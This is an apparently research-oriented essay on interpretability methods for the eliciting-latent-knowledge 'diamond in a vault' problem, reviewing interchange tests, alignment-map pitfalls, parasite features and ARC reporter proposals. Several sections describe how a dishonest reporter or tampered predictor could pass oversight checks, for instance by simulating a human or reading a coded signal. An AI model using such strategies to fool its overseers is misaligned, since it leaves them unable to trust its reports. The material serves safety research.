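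Kim recommends using occlusion, return visits to a place, and clues that matter only later to test whether a model keeps track of hidden states. The video models described earlier often failed under occlusion without any tampering, even though the hidden object mattered for later frames. Those experiments measured only the models' predictions and swapped no internal values, so they couldn't identify a variable that tracked the object.

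Because D may be missing, the Alignment Research Center has also looked for methods that require only that tampering differ from the normal mechanism.

### A board that the network never sees

Othello-GPT is the best-known example of a network that represents a world it cannot observe. Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 to predict legal next moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without any pictures of the board. They trained probes to decode the state of each square from the network's activations, then changed the activations so that the probes decoded a different board. According to Richens and Everitt, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when the network would not have encountered such a board in training.

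Li and colleagues labelled the discs black or white and found that linear probes read the board poorly. In 2023, Neel Nanda found that linear probes work well if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other, but the two predict different results in an interchange test. Suppose the source has a black disc on some square with Black to move, and White is to move in the base. Swapping in "black" should put a black disc on that square, while swapping in "mine" should put a white one there. If the tester used only pairs in which the same player is to move, the two predictions would match, and the test could not show which labelling the network uses.

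The board corresponds to D in the vault, and the set of legal moves corresponds to O. Unlike D and O, the board and the legal moves differ in ordinary games, because two boards can allow the same moves now but different moves later. Anyone who knows the rules can work out the board from the moves played, so labels are easy to get. The probes tested the input side and the edits tested the output side, but the two checks were not independent because the edits used directions taken from the probes rather than values copied from another game.

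Othello differs from the vault mainly in having no equivalent of tampering. The list of moves is always accurate, and every square may affect which moves are legal later, so tracking the whole board keeps helping the network predict moves. If a camera feed is permanently false, tracking the real vault no longer helps predict what the camera will show.

### States between the first and the last

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) studied a language model with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each program has 6 to 10 actions, such as moving, turning or putting down a marker. The training text gives the grid before and after the program, followed by the actions, but leaves out the grids in between. These missing grids would help the model predict the next action. For instance, if the robot is one square away from its final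 position, the last action is probably a move.

Jin and Rinard wanted to know whether the model represents the intermediate grids, but they point out that the training text may not determine what those grids are. Suppose a program contains "put a marker" followed by "turn right". Normally the marker appears after the first action. But the final grid would be the same if the first action sent the robot to a random square, and the second brought it back, put down the marker and turned the robot. Both sets of rules fit the training text, but they give different intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard call a hidden value "bound" if every set of rules that fits the training text gives it the same value, and "free" otherwise. In the vault, the output of the rule for O is free on inputs with tampering if the training data contains only ordinary recordings.

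Jin and Rinard used a second set of rules to check how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. A probe trained on the correct intermediate grids may reach high accuracy by learning to execute the programs itself. So they also trained a probe on the grids that the alternative rules would produce, using the same language model rather than training a second one on those rules. If the alternative grids are no harder to learn but the second probe does worse, some of the first probe's success must come from what the language model learned. They concluded that their model had learned to represent the hidden grids, and that its representations extended to new sequences of actions.

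In this experiment, the rules of the small programming language supplied all the labels, and the alternative rules provided cases in which two hypotheses about the hidden state differ. But Jin and Rinard only read the activations, so they tested the input side and left open whether the language model uses the intermediate grids to predict an action.

### Stories with more than one point of view

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) uses interchange tests on stories in which the world differs from what an observer knows. Two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the researchers ask the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct what one character believes a container holds. The story can also state whether one character sees what the other does. If Carla fills a cup with coffee and Bob can't see her, the cup contains coffee, but the correct answer about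 Bob's belief is "unknown".

The results suggest that the model works out a belief when a question requires it, instead of storing each belief as a finished fact. It marks characters, objects and drinks by their order in the story, and stores related marks together. When a question names a character and an object, the model uses these marks to look up the drink. A sentence about who can see whom creates another mark, which the model uses to retrieve what the observed character did and add it to the observer's beliefs.

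The correct result of a swap depends on what the location holds. If it holds the drink itself, copying it from a story about coffee into a story about beer should make the model answer "coffee". If it holds a mark meaning "the second drink", the model should answer with whichever drink comes second in the story that receives the copy. A tester who expects the location to hold the drink itself would count the second result as a failure, even though the model tracks the belief correctly. The predictor in the vault example might likewise store a reference to the place where it keeps the diamond's location, and look that location up only when the forecast requires it.

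The text of each story states who did what and who saw it, so the stories supply both the inputs that separate the world from the observer's view and the labels for them. The swaps test both sides, because the source determines the value carried over and the answer to the base question shows its effect. But the task is easier than the vault in three ways. First, the model has to answer questions about beliefs, so it needs to represent them, while a camera predictor doesn't need to represent an overseer's beliefs. Second, the text states who can see what. Third, Bob only lacks information about the cup, whereas a human watching a hidden theft has a false belief. The nearest counterpart to the theft would be a story in which Bob sees a cup of tea and mistakes it for coffee.

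### Measurements that someone can fool

The benchmark by Roger and colleagues includes deceived observers. Besides the vault programs described earlier, it has three datasets, each with several measurements that can all be positive even when the desired outcome has not occurred.

| Dataset | Counterpart of D | Counterpart of O | Source of the true labels | Model | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
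| Diamond in a vault | The diamond is in the list after the program has run | All three measurements of the vault are positive | Running the program | Codegen 350M | 25,000 in each of 8 versions |
| Generated stories | An AI's company really has the profit it was told to make | The bank's website, a phone call and the transaction records all indicate the profit | GPT-4's reading of the story | Pythia 1.4B | 3,825 |
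| Text properties | A text meets the last condition in a list | The revised text has all three features that this condition would have added | GPT-4's reading of the text | MPT 7B | 5,313 |
| Function correctness | A function does what its description requires | It passes all its tests | Reference solutions, some by GPT-4 | Codegen 2B | 113,560 |

In the simplest example from the function dataset, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first number instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so all measurements are positive even though the function is wrong.

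In each case, a classifier is measured by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. Roger and colleagues use the true labels of the untrusted examples only to choose which techniques to present, to score those techniques, and to train a comparison model as a ceiling on performance.

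The two baselines are ordinary fine-tuning, either on trusted examples alone or on all the measurements. Most of the other techniques start from a model trained to predict the measurements, and they differ in which variable of the toy model they are likely to find:

- A probe trained on the trusted examples may find either D or O, because the two agree there.
- "Probing for evidence of tamper" learns to recognise examples on which the measurements disagree with each other. Its target is therefore close to T.
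- "Dirtiness probing" learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones. This too is closer to T than to D.
- "Probing after concept erasure" first removes the direction in the activations that separates examples with all-positive measurements from the rest, which is an attempt to remove O. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that what remains is D.
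- "Exclusion fine-tuning" retrains the model but leaves some untrusted examples out of the training for the overall prediction, so that the model has less reason to connect signs of tampering with a positive result.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the baselines. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. According to one passage, none came close, but according to a summary table and the discussion, they nearly matched it. When fake positives were common relative to real ones, concept erasure did better than the two techniques for detecting tampering or strangeness.

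On the generated stories, all three techniques beat the baselines, and evidence of tampering did best. None came close to the ceiling, which was almost perfect. The probe trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank the fake positives above the real ones. For text properties, evidence of tampering again beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling. For function correctness, no technique beat the baselines.

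The technique that did best on both the stories and the texts thus looks for T. It can do well without finding D, because the task is only to distinguish real positives from fake ones. The validation set for the vault programs lacks the cases closest to (1, 1), so a high score there would show that something in the activations separates the two groups, but not that it is the diamond's presence.

The ceiling doesn't establish that the predictor contains D either. It comes from a model trained on the true labels, which can learn to work out the truth even when a model trained only to predict the measurements would not. For the function dataset, Roger and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model needs to compute correctness at all. A model can predict that the faulty addition function passes its tests by working out only 2 × 1 and 2 × 2. Their models also predicted individual measurements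 poorly for the functions, scoring 0.77 on the same kind of score, compared with 0.97 for the vault programs, so a failure to find the truth in the function dataset may reflect a weak predictor.

All these techniques train a probe or retrain the model. None copies a value from one run into another, so the probes test at most the input side. But the vault programs provide what an interchange test would need, because running a program shows what happens to the diamond under any kind of tampering.

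For such a test, the base could be a program in which nobody does anything, and the source could be one in which the robber removes the diamond and altered functions keep all three measurements positive. Swapping in the source's value at a location in the measurement predictor should turn all three predicted measurements negative if that location holds D, and leave them positive if it holds O. In a second source, the robber could replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and leave the functions unaltered. Swapping D should again turn all three predictions negative, while swapping a variable for the vault's contents should leave the hardness prediction positive.

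## Can a pass come from the search method instead of the network?

Suppose a location in the measurement predictor passes both tests as D on the vault programs, where every label is correct. The pass could still come from the search method. Distributed alignment search adjusts an alignment map until the swaps give the expected outputs. A map with enough freedom can get those outputs from a network that doesn't contain D, or by joining two parts of the network that normally don't interact.

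### Maps that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examine what happens when the alignment map can be any reversible function and not just a rotation, as the formal definition allows. They prove that every network then passes all interchange tests for every algorithm that solves the task, provided five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
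- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network's units can hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can in effect identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and store it in one coordinate. Every output is reachable, so the map can also translate the swapped coordinates back into activations that produce the predicted output. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, since the map needs perfect information about the network and its activations.

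In the vault, even a predictor without D could therefore pass. The predictor that stops as soon as it detects tampering never computes what happens to the diamond in a hidden theft. But if its activations still identify the footage and the actions, an unrestricted map could compute this from them and supply the missing value. The tester would then have found D in the map rather than in the predictor. On a theft that nobody could label, the value would be whatever the map extrapolates from its training examples.

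The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps. They used the small network that compares two pairs of objects, which Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce distributed alignment search. When the map was a rotation, the score for the two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments. When it was a reversible neural network, the score was close to perfect in all three layers. So the earlier conclusion about where the network holds the comparisons depended on the kind of map. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent.

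One exception was the algorithm that only copies the first object, for which scores stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. When the training set was cut from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, the map fitted over 99 per cent of those examples, so the researchers suspect that the map lacked the capacity to fit the larger set.

Scores were even higher with Pythia, a family of language models. The task is to predict the next word in a passage. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The hypothesis has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order again or in reverse. A flexible map matched this hypothesis almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000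 training steps, but the most complex map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage of training. The score with rotations rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If testers allow only rotations, they may miss variables that a network encodes along curves or in other non-linear ways. If they allow any map, a pass carries no information. The researchers know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes, and suggest deciding case by case how the network is likely to encode the variable.

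### A pathway the network does not use

A restriction to straight directions doesn't settle the matter either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

H₁ = x, H₂ = 0, H₃ = x

output = 0 × H₁ + 2 × H₂ + 1 × H₃ = x

H₁ varies with the input, but the output ignores it. H₂ could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. Only H₃ carries x to the output. Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source:

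| Direction swapped | Hidden units after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| H₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| H₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Halfway between H₁ and H₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Neither H₁ nor H₂ passes alone, but the direction halfway between them passes perfectly. The two inputs differ in H₁, so they have different positions along this direction, and the swap moves the base to the source's position. But the direction also points partly along H₂, so the swap moves H₂ away from 0 for the first time, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call H₁ causally disconnected and H₂ dormant. They consider it an illusion that the network stores x along the combined direction.

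Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Distributed alignment search found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but it was in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer that earlier manual analysis had judged to play a negligible role. An MLP layer's output weights ignore many directions in its hidden activations, which gives the search many disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones. Makelov and colleagues also found a single direction that does seem to carry the names' positions, and supported this with further experiments on how other components use it. They expect fewer illusions in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

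*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test for an illusion by repeating the swap along only the part of the direction that the later weights respond to, and they call the direction illusory if the effect becomes much smaller. Wu and colleagues apply this test to H₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries x. The output weights respond only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the relevant part of H₃'s direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so H₃'s direction counts as an illusion by this test too.

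This figure depends on leaving the part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5, but the rejected direction then also gives 5. At the shortened length, the rejected direction gives 2.6, which makes it look better than H₃. The criterion therefore fails to pick out H₃ at either length, which supports the reply's broader point. Wu and colleagues argue that a network's activations will usually vary partly along directions that later weights ignore, and that interpretability methods should be able to discover this fact about the network's geometry.

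Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. In the MLP layers, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was between 0.0 and 4.2 per cent, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues measured how far a swap shifted the model's preference between the two names, while Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4 per cent as a failure to find anything.

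The dispute is partly about what "the network contains x" should mean. Makelov and colleagues concede that the same mathematics could be described as two directions that carry the same variable and normally cancel out. But they think it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components really contains such a pair. How the direction behaves on inputs outside the test matters more to an overseer. In the tiny network, the halfway direction tracks x on every input, so reading it would do no harm, but in the vault a combined direction can track the wrong variable.

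### Reading one feature and driving another

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general case, in which the two directions concern different things. One direction separates inputs by some feature, and the other steers the output. The network may normally use both. If the alignment map joins them, a swap makes the feature appear to control the output, though it does not in the network's own computation.

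Their theorem has three assumptions. First, the network has a steering direction: whenever an activation lies beyond a threshold δ_steer on one side, the output shows a certain behaviour, and beyond the same threshold on the other side it shows the opposite. Second, it has a discriminative direction: inputs with the feature lie beyond a threshold δ_disc on one side and inputs without it lie beyond δ_disc on the other. Third, the activations are sufficiently well separated:

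gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 × δ_disc)

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any activation and the steering threshold, "spread" is the greatest distance along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class, and "max" is the greatest distance of any activation from zero along the steering direction. The discriminative and steering directions must also not be parallel.

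The third assumption is an inequality guaranteeing that the map can scale differences by a factor that is neither too small nor too large. The map multiplies the difference between two inputs along the discriminative direction by this factor and applies the result along the steering direction. Inputs from different classes are at least 2 × δ_disc apart, and the factor must be large enough for that difference to move even the most extreme activation across to the opposite threshold. It must also be small enough that the differences within a class don't push any activation across a threshold.

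Under these assumptions, there is a reversible linear map with which the network passes the test as if the feature controlled the output, even if the directions are at right angles and the subjects are unrelated. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

They tested this on Pythia-1b, which handles ordinary gender and number agreement well, using a rule that no competent model of English should follow. Under this rule, the gender of a singular subject determines the number of the verb, so "a man next to the counter" takes "is" and "a woman next to the counter" takes "are". They allowed a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotated all the activations and then applied a linear map to just two coordinates. Swaps under this map made the wrong verb form much more likely. Rotations alone had some effect but could not consistently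 align the model with the rule.

The carry-one experiment used a hypothesis that researchers had actually proposed. To add 27 and 64, a person writes 1 and carries 1, which gives 91. The *MIB* benchmark suggests that a language model may hold a variable for whether there is a 1 to carry. If we replace its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should become 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama3.1-8b, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed this test with high accuracy.

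Sutter and colleagues then removed the two coordinates from the model's activations. Its accuracy on addition problems fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed two random dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13 points. Removing the coordinates therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than removing random dimensions, but far less than expected if addition depended on them. They conclude that the coordinates are sufficient to control the tens digit but not necessary for addition. Llama may still hold a real carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

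Further trials suggest that such a map arises easily. The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one could also produce changes of amounts other than 10. In another experiment, the distinction between food and entertainment reviews could control the sentiment of the model's output. Because so many unrelated hypotheses pass, a pass gives little support to any one of them.

### Two composites in the vault

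A search in the vault can similarly combine the input side of one variable with the output side of the other. We call these composites "reads D, drives O" and "reads O, drives D". The input side determines whether the swap carries over D(s) or O(s), and the output side determines which variable the swap changes. The base's tampering still enters the computation afterwards if the swap changes D, but not if it changes O.

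| Candidate | Forecast after the swap | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D(s) or T(b) | 1 | 0 |
| O | O(s) | 0 | 1 |
| Reads D, drives O | D(s) | 0 | 0 |
| Reads O, drives D | O(s) or T(b) | 1 | 1 |

All four candidates behave alike on ordinary inputs, but each has a different pair of results on the two tests, so the tests together can distinguish them. However, "reads O, drives D" passes Test 1, which anyone can score. It fails only Test 2, and scoring Test 2 requires knowing that the diamond is gone from the tampered source.

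A small example shows how little freedom the map needs. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, d and t, equal to D and T, and the later layers forecast a diamond if either number exceeds 1/2. The correct map for D picks out d. Another reversible linear map uses d + t as its first coordinate and t as its second. The first coordinate exceeds 1/2 exactly when O = 1, so it reads O, even though the network has not yet computed O. If we swap the first coordinate and leave the second at the base's value, the layer ends up with t unchanged and

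d_new = d_s + t_s − t_b

On ordinary inputs t is always 0, so d_new = d_s. The swap produces the same activations as the correct one, so comparing outputs or internal values cannot distinguish the two maps. In Test 1, d becomes −1, but t is still 1 and the forecast still shows a diamond. In Test 2, d becomes 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the diamond stays in the picture when it should vanish. The false map fails only two of the 16 ordered pairs, those in which the source is a hidden theft and the base has no tampering, so its IIA as D is 87.5 per cent.

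This mistake has the same structure as a parasite feature, because the map links O to D in a direction the network never uses. But D is a cause of O, whereas Sutter and colleagues require the two directions in a parasite feature to be causally unrelated. The network with the redundant "or T" from the discussion of the two tests gets the same scores, but that network computes the misleading variable itself, and here the search creates it.

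The consequences depend on how the overseer uses the location. Reading a "reads O, drives D" location on a suspect plan gives a 1 for every hidden theft. The outward swap, which moves the plan's value into a recording where the diamond stays, never raises an alarm. The inward swap still works, because it takes its value from an ordinary theft and relies only on the output side. A "reads D, drives O" location gives correct readings even in a hidden theft, but the inward swap removes the diamond from every picture and so misses the tampering.

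The table assumes that a swap overwrites the driven variable with the value it reads. A linear map instead adds the difference between source and base, which changes the result for the composite "reads D, drives O". In Test 1 the real diamond is gone in both recordings, so the difference in D is 0, the picture keeps its diamond, and the composite passes both tests as D. The tester can detect the composite by choosing (1, 1) as the base, for example by hanging a photograph in front of the lens and leaving the real diamond on the pedestal. D then falls from 1 to 0, and the composite removes the diamond from the picture, while a location that holds D leaves it there. This version of Test 1 is also easy to stage and score, so it should be run alongside the original.

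### Safeguards and their limits

Restricting the search to rotations rules out the map that uses d + t and t, because a rotation cannot represent it, but similar mistakes remain possible. Suppose the search settles on a direction 30 degrees away from d towards t. Between ordinary inputs, a swap moves d three quarters of the way to its new value, far enough to cross the threshold of 1/2. Test 1 also comes out as it should for D. In Test 2, d falls only from 1 to 0.68, so the diamond wrongly stays. Any angle between 22.5 and 45 degrees gives the same results. The loss would somewhat favour directions closer to d, because it also depends on how confident the forecast is, and the swap is complete only at 0 degrees. The restriction helps, but the score alone doesn't show that the search has reached the right angle.

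Testing on held-out inputs can show that a map has only memorised its examples. In their experiments on completing a sentence with a name, Sutter and colleagues at first used different sentences for training and evaluation but allowed the same names in both. When they also separated the names, even a complex map could no longer match the hypothesis to the randomly initialised model. For the trained model, the complex map still scored perfectly and a rotation scored fairly high. The near-perfect scores on random networks therefore seem to depend on reusing names from training.

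The false map in the vault involves no memorisation, and it will pass on any number of new ordinary recordings and new versions of Test 1 because d + t follows a simple rule. To expose it, the held-out inputs would have to include hidden thefts whose outcome somebody knows. If the tester has only a few of these, it may be better to save them for evaluation, because a flexible map could fit them one by one if they were used in the search.

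Random networks provide another check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain, and a standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper recommends applying the whole interpretability method to B randomised copies of the network as well, and computing

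p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. In a test of this kind on BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer, but they did not score significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random copies.

Repeating an interchange test on predictors with random weights would expose flexible maps that succeed without any training of the network. It probably wouldn't expose "reads O, drives D". That composite needs a direction that already controls the diamond in the forecast, and a predictor with random weights is unlikely to have one that a linear map can use. The composite would therefore score well on the trained predictor and badly on the random ones, just as a real D would. A more demanding control is to search for a variable that should not exist, as Sutter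 and colleagues did with gender and verb number. If the search can also make the colour of the wall control whether the diamond appears, its success with D is only weak evidence that the network contains D.

Ablation, which means removing part of the activations or setting it to a fixed value, helped to cast doubt on the carry variable. But a network can use a component and still work without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input X that is 0 or 1:

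A = X

B = X

Y = A or B

If we set B to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and vice versa. A search for the smallest part of the network that preserves the behaviour can therefore return either "only A matters" or "only B matters". Both answers are wrong, and a preference for simpler explanations can't decide between them because A and B are interchangeable.

An interchange test can show whether the network uses A, B or both. With X = 0 as the base and X = 1 as the source, swapping only A changes the output to 1, which contradicts "only B matters". Swapping only B likewise contradicts "only A matters", so the network must use both. The result also depends on the inputs, because with X = 1 as the base and X = 0 as the source, neither single swap changes the output. We knew in advance where the two pathways were in this example, but finding the swaps that separate them in a large network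 is an open problem. Interchange tests still provide evidence that ablation cannot, and the possibility of a false pass is no reason to return to ablation alone.

The example also limits what we can conclude from Llama's small loss of accuracy. Sutter and colleagues treat their ablation as strong evidence rather than proof, because other parts of a language model can compensate for a missing component. The vault poses a different problem, because its false map is built from d and t, both of which the predictor uses. Removing them would ruin the predictor's forecasts, so the false map would pass an ablation check.

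Sutter and colleagues also plotted "intervention landscapes" by moving test inputs to many points in the plane of the two learned coordinates and recording how the output changed at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural inputs lay in the regions where the model produces singular and plural verbs. For gender and verb number, the two groups of inputs differed along one diagonal and the output regions along the other, and all the original inputs lay in one region where the output didn't change. The direction that distinguishes the inputs is therefore not the one that normally controls the output.

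In a plot of ordinary vault recordings, any map the search found would place thefts in the region that produces an empty pedestal and the other recordings in the region that produces a diamond. D and O have the same value on these inputs, so the reading and driving directions line up. A hidden theft would appear at a new point, with d = 0 and t = 1. The plot would show that the forecast there contains a diamond, but only someone who knew the diamond was gone could see that the map had grouped this point with the wrong recordings.

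Another check is to measure how far a swap takes the network from the states it reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* does this with the earth mover's distance, roughly the least total movement needed to rearrange one cloud of points into another. The paper tested three methods: patching along the average difference between two groups, editing with sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into many features), and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were farther from ordinary ones than two sets of ordinary activations were from each other.

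Such a departure can be harmless if it lies along directions the later layers ignore, but not if it activates a silent pathway like H₂ in the copying network. Parasite features can be harder to detect, because their steering direction may be in normal use and a swap may put the network into a state it often reaches from other inputs. The false map in the vault produces no departure in ordinary swaps, and in Test 2 it leaves the base's activations unchanged.

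If several maps pass, a tester can use their disagreements. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports an exhaustive search for explanations of small networks that had learned simple logical functions. Many different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For the vault, the tester could repeat the search from many starting points, keep every map that passes the available tests, and apply them all to a suspect plan.

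In the small example, both d and d + t pass on ordinary inputs and in Test 1. They give the same reading for any plan without tampering, but for a hidden theft d gives 0 and d + t gives 1. The overseer can see this disagreement without a label and treat it as a reason to block the plan. The method works only if the searches find both maps. If every run ends at d + t, every map gives 1 for a hidden theft, which wrongly indicates that the diamond is there.

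## Can causal tests be used to obtain an honest reporter?

An interchange test examines one candidate location for one variable. Christiano and colleagues wanted something more general, a reporter that could answer many questions about the vault. Such a reporter is hard to train because the human simulator gives the same answers as the direct translator wherever people can check them. A causal test might distinguish the two during training, by editing the predictor's state and measuring how each reporter's answers change.

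### Changing one answer and recomputing the rest

In the results of its 2022 prize competition, the Alignment Research Center credits Abram Demski with a proposal of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Run the predictor on an input and let a human question the reporter about it.
2. Pick a question and a different answer to it, either at random or at the human's suggestion. For example, "What if the diamond were not on the pedestal?"
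3. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give the new answer.
4. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on the changed values.
5. Ask the reporter a variety of other questions about the edited state.
6. Have the human judge whether the new answers are plausible.

Unlike an interchange test, this proposal doesn't require the human to know where the diamond really is. The reporter determines the edit, and the human only judges whether the answers fit the supposition.

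An example shows why this should favour the direct translator. Suppose nobody enters the vault, the diamond stays, and any thief would approach from outside the camera's view. We ask what would be different if the diamond were gone.

| Question | Original answer | Direct translator after the edit | Human simulator after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond on the pedestal? | Yes | No | No |
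| Does the camera show a diamond? | Yes | No | No |
| Did a thief come? | No | No | Yes |

The direct translator reads D, so the smallest edit sets D to 0. Recomputing then changes the forecast to an empty pedestal. The predictor computes D after it computes whether a thief comes, so the edit doesn't change whether a thief comes. The human simulator reads only the footage and the actions. The predictor computes the footage last, so editing it changes nothing else. The simulator then concludes, as a person would on seeing an empty pedestal, that a thief took the diamond.

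A judge who interprets the question causally expects the effects of the missing diamond to change and its possible causes to stay the same. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation and the simulator's don't. But the judge has to ask about the thief to tell them apart, because the two reporters agree on the other two questions, just as D and O agree on every swap between ordinary inputs.

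### A reporter with no fixed place to read

The proposal relies on the smallest edit changing what the predictor computes about the diamond, not just what the reporter answers. The Alignment Research Center thinks this is much easier to achieve if the reporter is "local", meaning each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables, but doubts that this is possible in general.

One of its examples is a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position in the list may depend on the order in which the predictor detects things. "The diamond is on the pedestal" might be line 12 on one input and line 4,310 on another, so even a direct translator has to search the list.

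Suppose the translator answers "no" if it finds no such line. The smallest edit may then be to garble one word of the line. If the predictor has already recorded "a guard is looking at the diamond" elsewhere, and the recomputation doesn't reach that second line, the translator will report both that the diamond is gone and that a guard is looking at it. The human will find this implausible, so the test will penalise the translator, the reporter it was supposed to favour.

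This counterexample assumes that storage varies between inputs in a way that no practical rule for edits can follow. Llama's storage varies a little in this way when it tracks beliefs in stories, because it marks each drink by its place in the order, but researchers could still find the marks and swap them. Interchange tests also depend on storage being regular, because an alignment map normally assigns a variable to the same units or directions on every input.

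### A small edit that works as a coded message

Without a fixed location for each fact, the trainer can't require the edit to happen in a particular place. One option is to accept whichever edit changes the fewest activations. The Alignment Research Center describes a dishonest reporter that would pass this version of the test:

1. The reporter checks a fixed part of the predictor's computation, called the signal.
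2. If the signal looks normal, the reporter behaves as a human simulator.
3. If the signal looks altered, the reporter reads the alteration as a code for a supposition, such as "the diamond is gone".
4. It then simulates a human who looks at the footage and answers questions under that supposition.

Suppose the signal consists of three units that are 0 on every normal run, and the pattern (1, 0, 0) stands for "the diamond is gone". Flipping one unit is then the smallest edit that changes the reporter's answer, whereas changing a realistic predictor's representation of the diamond might mean changing thousands. After that flip, the reporter answers that the diamond is gone, that the camera shows an empty pedestal and that no thief came, because a human asked to suppose the diamond gone would answer this way. These answers give the judge no reason to object. When a theft is hidden from the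 camera, the three units are still 0, so the reporter gives the human's mistaken conclusion that the diamond is safe.

The counterexample works only if several pessimistic assumptions all hold. Training must be able to find a reporter that contains both a decoder and a human simulator, and must not favour the direct translator for being simpler or faster. The measure of edit size must count the coded message as a smaller edit than an honest edit. The signal must also be regular enough on normal runs for the reporter to detect an alteration.

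Restricting edits to values that occur on ordinary runs, as interchange tests do, would rule out the pattern (1, 0, 0). However, a reporter could use two units that normally agree and treat a mismatch between them as the code. Each unit's value would then be one that occurs on ordinary runs.

A better safeguard might be to show the judge the predictor's new forecast alongside the reporter's answers. If the signal has no effect on the forecast, the predictor will still forecast a diamond while the reporter claims that the camera shows an empty pedestal. But this doesn't expose a reporter that reads O, because setting O to 0 on an ordinary recording changes the forecast just as setting D to 0 does. To tell a reporter that reads O from one that reads D, the trainer needs an input such as (1, 1), where a photograph hangs in front of the lens and the diamond is still there. Setting D to 0 leaves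 that forecast unchanged, while setting O to 0 changes it to an empty pedestal. With this safeguard, the proposal needs the same kind of tampered inputs as an interchange test.

Christiano and colleagues anticipated the general difficulty when they discussed checking a reporter's answers for consistency across inputs. They suspect that some dishonest strategy can always pass, since otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. But they call their argument far from watertight, and think that with some consistency check, a dishonest strategy might need much more computation to pass than direct translation does.

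### Penalising what the reporter reads

The penalty on "downstream" dependence also assumes that the direct translator reads earlier parts of the computation than the human simulator does, but it involves no edits. Christiano and colleagues compare it to attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a network and preferring components attached to earlier layers. The reporter chooses which activations to read, and its penalty is the total computation the predictor needed to produce them. The reporter's own computation must also be penalized, or the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

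This penalty fails in the case of the careful robber described earlier, who rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. A reporter can save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it has established that either the diamond will be there or the human will think so.

This counterexample works without a coded message or scattered storage, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that the predictor is so large that inferring each further variable takes a lot of computation, so the reporter can save computation overall by looking for a reason to stop early. The second is that at least some training examples resemble the careful robber, because otherwise the shortcut would not help the reporter in training.

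Entrants in the prize competition suggested several variations, and the Alignment Research Center found a counterexample to each:

- **A fixed set of activations for each question.** A predictor that stores its claims in unpredictable places leaves even an honest reporter unable to answer.
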